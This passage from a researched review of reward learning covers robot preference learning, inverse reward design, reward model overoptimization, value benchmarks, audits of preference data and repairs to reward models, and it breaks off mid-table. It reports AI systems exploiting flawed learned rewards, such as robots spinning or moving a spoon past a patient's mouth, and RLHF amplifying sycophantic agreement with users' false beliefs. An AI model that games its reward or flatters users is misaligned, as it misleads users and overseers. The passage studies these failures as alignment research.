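Their robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. Wide variation could equally mean that the person does not care about the feature, so the robot tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. It then assumes that the person paid close attention to that feature in the new demonstrations and little attention to it in the old ones. For the other features, it assumes the opposite.

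In simulation, this worked better than asking about randomly chosen features. The researchers then recruited 12 people to guide a real robot arm carrying a mug. Each participant gave new demonstrations under three conditions. The learned reward changed by −0.018 with no guidance, −0.016 after participants watched the robot's own attempt, and +0.021 after an explanation that named the neglected feature, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the worst and best available paths.

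The improvement depended on the assumption about attention. Without that assumption, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the assumption in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanation did influence people's demonstrations, since most reported emphasising the named feature, whereas after watching the robot they often misidentified the problem. But the main benefit of the explanation may have been to justify an assumption about what people were attending to. It didn't reduce their workload, and equal numbers preferred the explanation and watching the robot.

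Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, replace the extra demonstrations with comparisons, which are physically easier. The robot keeps what it learned about the features that the demonstrations covered well, starts afresh on the unclear ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then chooses the pair of paths whose comparison should tell it most. The probability of picking path A over path B is

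σ(Σᵢ βᵢwᵢ(φᵢ(A) − φᵢ(B))),

and if the robot has asked the person to focus on certain features, it sets βᵢ to zero for all the others.

With simulated people, starting afresh on the unclear features improved the result by an average of 13 per cent after five questions, and by 30.8 per cent in the best case. Another 12 real participants then compared simulated paths, answering 10 questions for each of two tasks in each of four conditions. Targeting the questions improved the learned reward significantly, as did explaining them, and each made the other more effective. Participants found the questions easier to answer with an explanation, but their rankings of the four conditions showed no clear preference.

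The explanations have a drawback, because some participants did not want to judge one feature in isolation. One liked balancing the features, and another was unsure how much priority to give the one the robot had named. Suppose a person gives distance from her body a weight of 1 and an upright cup a weight of 2. Path A is better by 1 on distance, and path B is better by 1 on uprightness. If she considers only distance, as instructed, she picks A 73 per cent of the time. If she weighs both features, she picks A 27 per cent of the time, and a robot that assumes she followed the instruction will infer a weight of −1 for distance, as though she wanted the arm closer to her.

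Even people who follow the instruction give no information about how to trade off the named feature against the others. In some of the simulations, the learned reward improved over the first few explained questions and then got worse. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation as the robot's uncertainty falls, but they have not tested this with people.

### Values that are not on the list

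Both methods are limited to questions about features on a list of candidates. Language models can lengthen such a list, but *Robots That Know What to Ask* used one, GPT-5.2, to shorten it. The researchers asked it whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task, and dropped the features for which the answer was no. This spares people questions about the fork on the table. It would also remove anything that matters to one person but not to most, such as living near a particular woman on the other side of the city.

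The tasks are small, and in both studies the experimenters told participants the four aims: to hold the mug level, to carry it low over the table, and to avoid both the laptop and any people. They also made sure that every explanation named the right feature. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the explanation. The results are good evidence that people can convey an aim they already have in mind once a robot directs them to it, but much weaker evidence that a robot could discover an aim nobody had mentioned.

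Feature traces come closer, because they let a person add a feature to the list. But the robot must be able to compute the new feature from its data. In the 2020 experiments, those data were the positions of its joints and of nearby objects, or the orientation of its hand. Ana's assistant has data only on rents, sizes and gardens, so a trace could not teach it where her mother lives.

A harder test would let people use their own preferences without revealing them to the experimenters, then check the learned objective against choices the participants made weeks later. The researchers would no longer have an exact measure of error, but they would find out whether a low β leads a robot to ask about the right thing when no one has told the robot or the participant what that is.

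## Experiments in which the right answer is known

To measure a learner's error exactly, researchers write the true reward function themselves, use it to generate demonstrations or comparisons, and give the learner only those data. They then train an agent on the learned reward and score its behaviour with the true one. They can also train a second agent directly on the true reward. If the second agent succeeds where the first failed, the failure came from the learned reward rather than the task or the training method.

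### A reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a mobile robot. She wants the robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and pictures a map of grass and dirt paths. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. If it takes her reward function literally, it has no reason to go around the lava.

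They proposed that the robot treat the reward function as evidence of what Alice wants, just as IRL treats behaviour as evidence. The robot assumes that she probably wrote something that works well on the map she had in mind:

P(written reward | true weights w) ∝ exp(β·w·φ̃).

Here φ̃ lists the feature totals that the reward Alice wrote leads to on her map, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Because her map has no lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero, and the reward she wrote is equally likely whatever she thinks of lava. The robot therefore learns that she dislikes grass but nothing about her view of lava.

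A robot that is uncertain about the weight of lava may still cross it. Suppose each step reduces the reward by 1, crossing a square of lava saves four steps, and the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely. Crossing then gains 4 on average, so a robot that maximises average reward would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst candidate weight, which is −10 here. Crossing is then worth 4 − 10 = −6, so the robot goes around.

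The method also worked when two sensors gave matching readings for every square on the training map but not for lava, which one identified as the target and the other as grass. Alice's reward might rely on either sensor, so the robot headed for a square that both identified as the target. In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each square, and the simulated Alice fitted her reward to examples of dirt, grass and target. Robots that used the method still drove into lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. All the robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

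A robot that plans for the worst also avoids good surprises, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid even a giant pot of gold. They expected the robot would eventually have to ask the designer about such cases. No human designer took part in the tests. The researchers picked Alice's reward function at random in the simpler versions and set its values by hand in the harder one. They left studies with people to future work.

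Two later papers extended the idea. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each of several environments, and the robot combines them, treating each as independent evidence about the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the written reward as a weighted sum of features but lets the true reward take other forms, as long as the robot can assign probabilities to them.

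### Accurate reward models that train bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, examined rewards learned from comparisons in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a point, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They trained an expert on the true reward, then added varying amounts of randomness to its actions to produce better and worse attempts. They used the true reward to label the better attempt in each of 52,326 pairs, and trained a neural network to learn a reward function from these labels.

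| Task | Test comparisons predicted | Success of agent trained on learned reward | Success of agent trained on true reward | Learned reward's score for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The learned rewards predicted new comparisons well, but agents trained on them behaved badly. The last column shows that in every task, the learned reward gave a higher score to the agent that did the task badly, so the bad behaviour cannot be explained simply by training failing to find a good policy.

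The feeding robot shows how this can happen. Let x be the spoon's position, with 0 at the patient's mouth, positive numbers in front of the face and negative numbers behind the head. A good reward would be −|x|, which is highest at the mouth. The learned reward behaved more like −x. The two rank all positions in front of the face identically, and nearly all the recorded attempts approached from the front. But −x keeps rising as the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin because fast movement was slightly correlated with reward in the training data. The test comparisons could not reveal either error because they came from the same kinds of attempt as the training data.

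The reaching robot did better as Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant features such as joint speeds. This didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward also depends on. Simulated errors in the comparisons made behaviour much worse but left test accuracy high. Some reward models with 99.5 per cent accuracy on held-out data produced worse agents than others with 98.5 per cent. The robot didn't learn to scratch with more data or a larger network, but it did much better when given a ready-made feature that recorded whether it had just scratched successfully.

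They also hid the food from the robot in the feeding task, which tests the effect of a missing feature. An agent trained on the true reward still succeeded 99 per cent of the time, so the robot did not need to see the food to do the task. An agent trained on a learned reward succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the reward model could observe the food and 4 per cent when it could not, so the reward model needed the food to learn what the task was. Without it, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

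*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion and compares it to a failure in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always on the right during training, and agents learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. But the CoinRun agents were trained on the true reward, so even a correct reward function does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal.

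The same weakness appears in reward models for text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, used chatbot replies scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and trained reward models on sets of comparisons that differed in the correlation between the two scores.

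| Correlation in training | Accuracy, new replies with the same correlation | Accuracy, new replies with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on familiar data would see accuracy fall by less than 2 points down the table, while accuracy on unfamiliar data fell by almost 7. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63, so ordinary data can be correlated enough to cause this problem.

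### How much optimisation a reward model can take

If a learned reward is good only near its training data, developers need to know how far they can optimise against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using human judges would have required too many judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised against a small model and used the gold model's score as the true reward.

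They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies and the small reward model picks one. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. The true score, starting from zero, followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

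The number α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors lower the score. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25. For best-of-n the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching this peak would take about 1,400 replies, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit. Its curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

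Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to replies unlike those in the training data, where the relation between the reward model's score and the true score no longer holds. The spinning robot arm had the same problem. Ordinary noise in the reward model would not explain the fall. Suppose its score were the true score plus independent, bell-shaped noise of equal variance. A reply rated 4 points above average would then be 2 points better on average, and one rated 8 points above average would be 4 points better. Optimisation would improve replies by less than the reward model's scores indicated, but it would never make them worse.

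Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score reached a higher peak. Reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and all of them improved with more data beyond that. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It kept the policy closer to the original without improving the true score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

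The gold model stands in for people, but a small reward model may resemble a large one more than it resembles a person. The experiment also leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they want, so it measures only part of the error that a deployed system would have.

Developers can also train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the true score. Correcting for the length of replies did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

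Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. They modelled the choice of a reply as picking from a list of independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, and proved that

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger K can't raise this limit, so developers should let K grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

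Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true score grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over that range, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, so returns to more data of the same kind diminish very quickly. For their smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and a curve in log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the two fit almost equally well. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They selected or reweighted existing replies, and left tests with human preferences and policy training to future work.

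### A value or the trait that came with it

In all these experiments the true reward was a formula or another model's score. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried to test whether language models pick up values. In their example, the user of a healthcare assistant keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and all of these doctors happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that has learned the value will recommend any doctor who explains things well, whereas one that has learned to prefer family medicine will recommend family doctors even if they explain little.

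Each question in the benchmark describes several choices that an invented user made between two AI agents. One agent always combines one value with one surface trait, and the other combines a different value with the opposite trait. In one legal example, the user prefers an agent that avoids harm and gives frequent updates to one that corrects past errors and reports only when necessary. The test question swaps the traits. The language model must predict whether the user would choose an agent that avoids harm but seldom reports, or one that corrects errors and reports often. Predicting the first agent counts as following the value.

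The benchmark uses eleven values. Six are duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as honesty and justice, and five come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition and security. Ashkinaze and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate surface traits, then kept 20 pairs that crowdworkers considered shallow, broadly applicable and fairly neutral. They combined values and traits in 400 ways across eight settings, including healthcare, finance and education. Each question included up to 40 examples of the user's choices. Nine models received 12,000 questions each and gave 104,725 usable answers in total.

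The models followed the value in 30 per cent of cases. On a smaller sample of 1,302 questions, Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step, or told them to follow the user's underlying values when these conflicted with shallow preferences.

| Model | Standard question | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
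| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |
| All nine | 30% | 25% | 33% |

More examples of the user's choices did not help. In three of five pairs of models from the same family, the smaller model followed the value more often. Results varied more with the value. Models followed tradition 51 per cent of the time and universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare, 42 per cent of the time, but followed honesty and self-improvement less often. On average, two models gave the same answer 74 per cent of the time. If each had followed the value at random in 30 per cent of cases, they would have agreed only 58 per cent of the time, so the models shared some tendencies.

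Badly written options could have produced a low score, so Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the options on people. When participants knew which value a user preferred, they predicted the intended choice in 91 per cent of 200 trials. When they knew which two combinations of value and trait were on offer, they matched each combination to the right option in 98 per cent of 210 trials. Language models scored 95 and 99 per cent on the same tasks. The models can therefore recognise a named value in an option, but they seldom inferred from a user's choices that the value was what mattered.

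### Interpreting the 30 per cent

The examples do not determine which answer is right. As with Ana's gardens and nearness, the recorded choices depend only on the sum of two weights, here one for the value and one for the trait, while the test depends on their difference. The benchmark therefore measures which reading the models default to when the evidence fits both. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, the robots had to recover a reward function that had generated the data. The benchmark's user, however, is invented, and the researchers stipulate that this user cared about the value.

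Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a worst case and that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. Some people care more about how often an assistant interrupts them than about a subtle difference in its priorities. In the legal example, both agents try to prevent mistakes in the team's communications, and the difference in how often they report is much easier to see than the difference in their priorities.

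The forced choice also exaggerates small leanings. If a model assigned a 55 per cent probability to the trait explaining the user's choices, its best guess would be the trait every time, and it would score zero. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, but a sensible observer wouldn't necessarily get that score. Human scores on the same questions would be a better standard, but the participants always knew the values in advance and never took that test. An assistant that can't tell which explanation is right should arguably ask the user, but the benchmark doesn't allow that answer.

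The result with explicit instructions is harder to dismiss. Even when told which kind of explanation to prefer, the models followed the user's value only 33 per cent of the time. But they still had to infer which value the user held, and they may have failed at that step.

The benchmark also involves no training, and the forum post *Do LLMs Learn Our Preferences or Just Our Behaviors?* points out that the models saw the user's choices only as examples in a prompt. The 30 per cent figure does not show what a reward model would learn from thousands of such comparisons, although Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that it reflects habits the models acquired in earlier training. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. The step-by-step condition limited them to a rationale of about 50 words, so its results are a poor guide to later models that reason at length before they answer.

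### Changing one trait at a time

The benchmark separates a value from a trait by varying which value appears with which trait. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar want preference learning in general to answer questions such as what a person would have chosen if a reply had been shorter but otherwise the same. They borrow their method from the analysis of medical treatments, with a pair of replies as the treatment and the person's choice as the outcome. Nobody observes what the same person would have chosen from a different pair.

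Ordinary data can still be used to answer the question under two conditions. The features have to capture everything in the text that affects the choice, which was not true of Ana's listings. Every combination of features also has to occur. The benchmark's examples are designed to break this second condition, and ordinary text can come close to breaking it because complete answers are rarely brief.

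Another condition is that the people who judge one kind of reply do not differ systematically from those who judge another, unless the data record the difference. Medical experts, for example, ask specialised questions, receive replies full of jargon, and may like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained on their choices could predict that everyone wants technical language in answers about medicine.

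Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this problem with a dataset in which some people had judged replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The two groups had also written different kinds of prompt. An augmented version of the dataset added artificial labels, so that each reply had a judgement on both criteria. This let the researchers vary how often the criterion matched the type of prompt, and test reward models on the combinations that were rare or missing in training.

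When the type of prompt and the criterion always matched, all three reward models scored below 55 per cent on the missing combinations, close to chance. Including some mismatched examples helped every model. Giving the model a separate output for each criterion also helped. The best version also trained a second network to predict the criterion from the reward model's internal representation of a reply, and penalised the reward model when the prediction was right. This discouraged the reward model from relying on the type of prompt. All three models were given the criterion for each judgement, whereas real users seldom state their aims.

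Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that better models can only partly make up for poor data. They recommend assigning prompts to people at random, asking people for their reasons, and deliberately varying particular features of the replies.

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) create unusual combinations of feature values artificially. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first agree on a short list of features. For a pandemic policy, these might include the share of people in a critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. A program then draws a value for each feature independently, so the features don't rise and fall together as they might in real data. It collects preferences between pairs of combinations that differ in at most two features, and fits a weight to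 each feature.

They tested the method on pandemic policy, insulin doses and motorway driving, and compared the learned and true rewards by how they ranked 500 real sequences of behaviour. The method did better than asking a language model to write the reward function directly, and at least as well as methods that learned from real behaviour. The 500 sequences came from agents being trained on the true reward, so this comparison could miss an error like the spinning arm, which appears only when an agent optimises the learned reward. Some of the invented combinations may also be physically impossible. The results don't show how well people would judge those, because the preferences came from a language model or from reward functions, which can rank impossible combinations as easily as any others.

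## Audits of preference data and reward models

Nobody knows the true reward function behind chatbot users' votes or paid raters' judgements. Auditors of real data therefore measure how strongly people's choices or a reward model's scores depend on traits that seem irrelevant, such as the length of a reply.

### How auditors look for a trait

The simplest method is regression. An auditor names some traits, records them for every pair of replies, and fits a formula such as

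P(A over B) = σ(a + b·z + c·ℓ),

where z is how much more of the trait A has than B, and ℓ is the difference in length. Suppose the fit gives a = 0, b = 0.3 for using lists and c = 0.2 for every extra hundred words. A reply with lists that is also 200 words longer than its rival then wins with probability σ(0.3 + 0.4), or 67 per cent. A simple count of wins would suggest that lists are worth 17 points, but between replies of equal length they are worth only 7. If replies with lists were always 200 words longer, no fit could separate the two effects, and the auditor would be as stuck as Ana's assistant was with gardens and nearness.

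A trait that predicts people's choices may only be correlated with what they were responding to. To get closer to the cause, an auditor can rewrite a reply to change only one trait, then score both versions. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 500 replies in Markdown, a notation for headings, bold text and lists, and then remove the notation without changing the words. Any difference between a reward model's scores for the two versions must come from the formatting. Length is harder to isolate, because cutting a reply in half usually removes some of its content.

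Both methods require someone to think of the trait first, whereas sparse autoencoders can suggest new ones. A neural network represents a text as a long list of numbers, each of which usually helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list from a set of components, only a few of which can be active for any one text. This restriction tends to produce components that people can recognise, such as "uses emojis" or "refuses the request".

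In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the differences between paired replies in seven preference datasets. Each autoencoder had 32 components, with about four active per pair. One language model described each component after seeing five examples, and another checked the description against 300 pairs it had not seen. In one dataset, some raters had explained their choices in writing. At least one active component matched the rater's explanation in 60 per cent of 5,000 cases, compared with 33 per cent for randomly chosen inactive components.

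The components also achieved, on average, 67 per cent of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices, so they capture much of what is predictable about these choices, but far from all of it. Movva and colleagues had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, so their results concern conversations where style and opinion can matter more.

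### What people chose

Length was the first bias to attract much attention. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite Singhal and colleagues (2024), who found that people preferred the longer reply in 56 to 63 per cent of pairs across open preference datasets. This imbalance was mild, but the scores of reward models trained on such data correlated strongly with length.

Movva and colleagues held length constant to see what else mattered. For some of the traits they studied, the table shows how much a reply's chance of winning changes when it has the trait.

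| Dataset | Trait | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, votes by visitors to a public website | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF, judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness | Carries out a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM, conversations about contentious topics | Will not give an opinion | −14 |
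| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Community Alignment, conversations about values | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit, votes on forum answers | Informal language or slang | +7 |

Raters in HH-RLHF preferred replies that refused unethical requests, whereas LMArena's visitors voted heavily against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Developers often mix such datasets, but a single score for each reply cannot represent both preferences.

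Hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the raters' penalty for mentioning sustainability, since three quarters of them described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the conversations and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. But a reward model could learn to penalize any mention of it, even when the user had asked about it. The penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF carries a similar risk. Raters may have wanted a helpful answer where one was possible, but a reward model could learn to prefer confident answers in every case.

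### Shortcuts in the tests themselves

Developers check reward models against benchmarks, which can contain the same sort of surface patterns. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for them. A language model reads examples without seeing which reply won, then writes small programs that test for patterns, such as whether a reply has more than a certain number of list items. The method keeps a pattern only if it predicts which reply won in one part of the data and again in another.

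They ran this search on RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark for reward models, and found shortcuts in five of its six subsets. In the Focus subset, length and heavy formatting predicted the losing reply. Markdown headers predicted the label in the factuality subset, and an opening phrase typical of a teacher predicted it in the maths subset. In the safety subset, an apologetic refusal predicted the label almost every time it appeared. None of the 95 candidate patterns survived testing in the subset on following precise instructions, although the search could have missed patterns that are hard to express as a short program.

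A reward model does not necessarily learn a shortcut that exists in its training data, and Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward models. In their other experiments, on sentence pairs used to train language classifiers, one pattern raised the odds of a label tenfold, yet neither of the two classifiers they trained relied on it. A strong pattern is also not always a flaw. If the right response to a dangerous request is to refuse it, the words of a refusal should predict the label.

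*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method for finding out what a reward model relies on. The method generated possible explanations for one model's scores on 50 pairs of replies, then used altered replies to filter those explanations. This left six candidate biases, including biases toward redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Further training on data built from these biases improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general performance.

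### How a small tilt towards agreement grows

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it endorses a user's false belief. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) cite this finding in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and work out when training amplifies such a bias.

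They analyse RLHF with a KL penalty, assuming that training reaches the best possible policy. That policy multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the reply's score and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Take a prompt that contains a false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the original model's replies that agree with the belief, and m₀ the average over its replies that correct it. Then

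odds of agreeing after training = (m₁ / m₀) × odds of agreeing before.

Agreement therefore grows if and only if m₁ is greater than m₀, provided that the original model sometimes agrees with the user and sometimes doesn't. If it always corrects the user, for example, training has no agreeing replies to promote.

Suppose the original model agrees 30 per cent of the time, and raters pick an agreeing reply over a correction in 60 per cent of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model turns this preference into a score gap of about 0.4. If every agreeing reply scores 0.4 more than every correction, then m₁/m₀ = e^(0.4β), with these results:

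| Pressure β | Share of replies that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

In this example, a 60–40 split among raters leads the chatbot to agree almost every time, even though the reward model captures the raters' preference accurately.

When scores vary within each group, weak and strong training can have opposite effects. Suppose corrections all score 0, while 90% of agreeing replies score −0.5 and the other 10% score 3. Agreeing replies average −0.15, and at β = 0.1 agreement falls slightly, because m₁ is about 0.99 and m₀ is 1. At β = 1, the high-scoring replies raise m₁ to about 2.6, so agreement rises. An auditor who compared only average scores would wrongly predict that agreement falls at β = 1.

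Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, had a language model write 64 replies to each question that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored the replies with public reward models. Corrections scored higher on average for most prompts, but agreeing replies scored higher for roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

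They next picked the highest-scoring of N replies from another language model. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts with a tilt towards it and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This result was not guaranteed, because the tilt had been measured on replies from a different model. The language model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before. The same mechanism may have contributed to the flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

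Raters might prefer agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shared misconceptions would matter most when raters judge replies to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that having someone else judge the replies would reduce sycophancy, and developers could test this fairly easily.

They also derive the smallest correction that stops agreement from growing, which subtracts (1/β)·log(m₁/m₀) from the score of every agreeing reply whenever that number is positive. In the example with the 60–40 split, the correction is 0.4, the same as the gap that the raters introduced. However, the correction needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a chatbot trained to score well may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as by choosing its facts selectively.

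### Easy cases, hard cases and a crude penalty

Most attempted fixes target length and formatting, which are easier to detect. Researchers often test these fixes on *RM-Bench* (2024), in which a reward model must pick the better of two replies. Each reply comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. In easy cases the better reply has the more elaborate style. In hard cases the worse reply does, and in normal cases the styles match. The questions are the same in all three cases, so "hard" refers only to the misleading style.

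A reward model that always chose the more elaborate reply would score 100 per cent on easy cases and 0 on hard ones, and one that always chose the plainer reply would do the reverse. A model that ignored style would do about equally well on both.

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters on 74,508 preference pairs. They estimated how giving more weight to each pair would change the model's errors on easy, normal and hard cases, and used these estimates to calculate new weights that should reduce errors on hard cases while increasing them on easy ones. They then retrained the model with the new weights, swapping the winner and the loser in the about 5 per cent of pairs whose weights were negative.

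For comparison, they tried a crude penalty based only on length. It gave a pair less weight the longer the preferred reply was relative to the rejected one, and it excluded pairs with extreme differences in length. The table shows the percentage of correct choices in one run of each method. RewardBench 2 is included as a check on other material.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average of the three | RewardBench 2 |
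|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 66.5 | 74.0 |
| Reweighted by estimated effect | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 65.7 | 72.5 |
| Reweighted by length alone | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 61.7 | 64.6 |

Scores on hard cases alone can't distinguish good judgement from a bias towards plain replies, because the better reply in a hard case is always the plainer one. The crude penalty gained 30 points on these cases, against about 12 for reweighting by estimated effect, but the easy column shows that it also introduced this bias. The unrepaired model did 46 points better when the better reply was the more elaborate one. Reweighting cut this gap to 20 points, while the crude penalty reversed it, leaving a model that did 26 points better when the better reply was the plainer one.

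A successful repair should lower the score on easy cases somewhat, because the unrepaired model was getting many of them right because of style. Without that help, its score should fall towards the 70 per cent it achieved on normal cases. A fall to 46 per cent means the repaired model was rejecting good replies because they were long. The normal column also shows that neither repair made the reward model better at recognising quality when style gave no clue.

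Wang and colleagues matched the crude penalty to the scale of their own weights and did not tune it, so a weaker penalty might have done better. The effect of their own repair persisted across five runs, with an average gain of 14.2 points on hard cases and an average loss of 14.0 on easy ones. But they used *RM-Bench* both to calculate the weights and to measure the improvement, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is an independent test.

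*RM-Bench* includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right response is to answer. As a side effect, the repair lowered accuracy on the easy versions of these questions by 44 points. Wang and colleagues traced most of the loss to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. The repair had treated these pairs as examples of length bias, although the preferred replies were long because they answered the question. Restoring the pairs' normal weight reduced the loss to 13 points and preserved the gain on hard cases.

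Sun and colleagues repaired reward models without retraining them. They used sparse autoencoders to find the ten components that responded most consistently to Markdown, then set those components to zero whenever the model scored a reply. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy on hard cases by an average of 7.3 points and preserved overall accuracy. Most of the formatting components were in the first few layers of the network, which suggests that formatting is easier to separate from a judgement of content than a quality like helpfulness would be.

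There is also evidence that reward models need not depend heavily on style. Wang and colleagues reproduce results in which a reward model trained on 40 million preference pairs scored 97.6 per cent on easy cases, 96.9 on normal ones and 93.5 on hard ones. *Personalized RewardBench* likewise found that scores on its benchmark do not rest on style. These results count against the idea that every reward model mainly detects long, tidy replies, but they don't exclude biases that the benchmarks leave out. *RM-Bench* covers only length and Markdown, and it reports that one reward model strongly preferred bare code to code with an explanation.

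### One bias in place of another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested how repairing a reward model affects a language model trained with it. They trained a small chatbot with a reward model from the same Skywork-Reward-V2 series as the one with 40 million pairs. This model scores 97.0 per cent on *RM-Bench*'s easy cases and 86.5 per cent on its hard ones, so it was already fairly resistant to style. They subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token (a word or piece of a word), and compared two strengths of penalty with no penalty.

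| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
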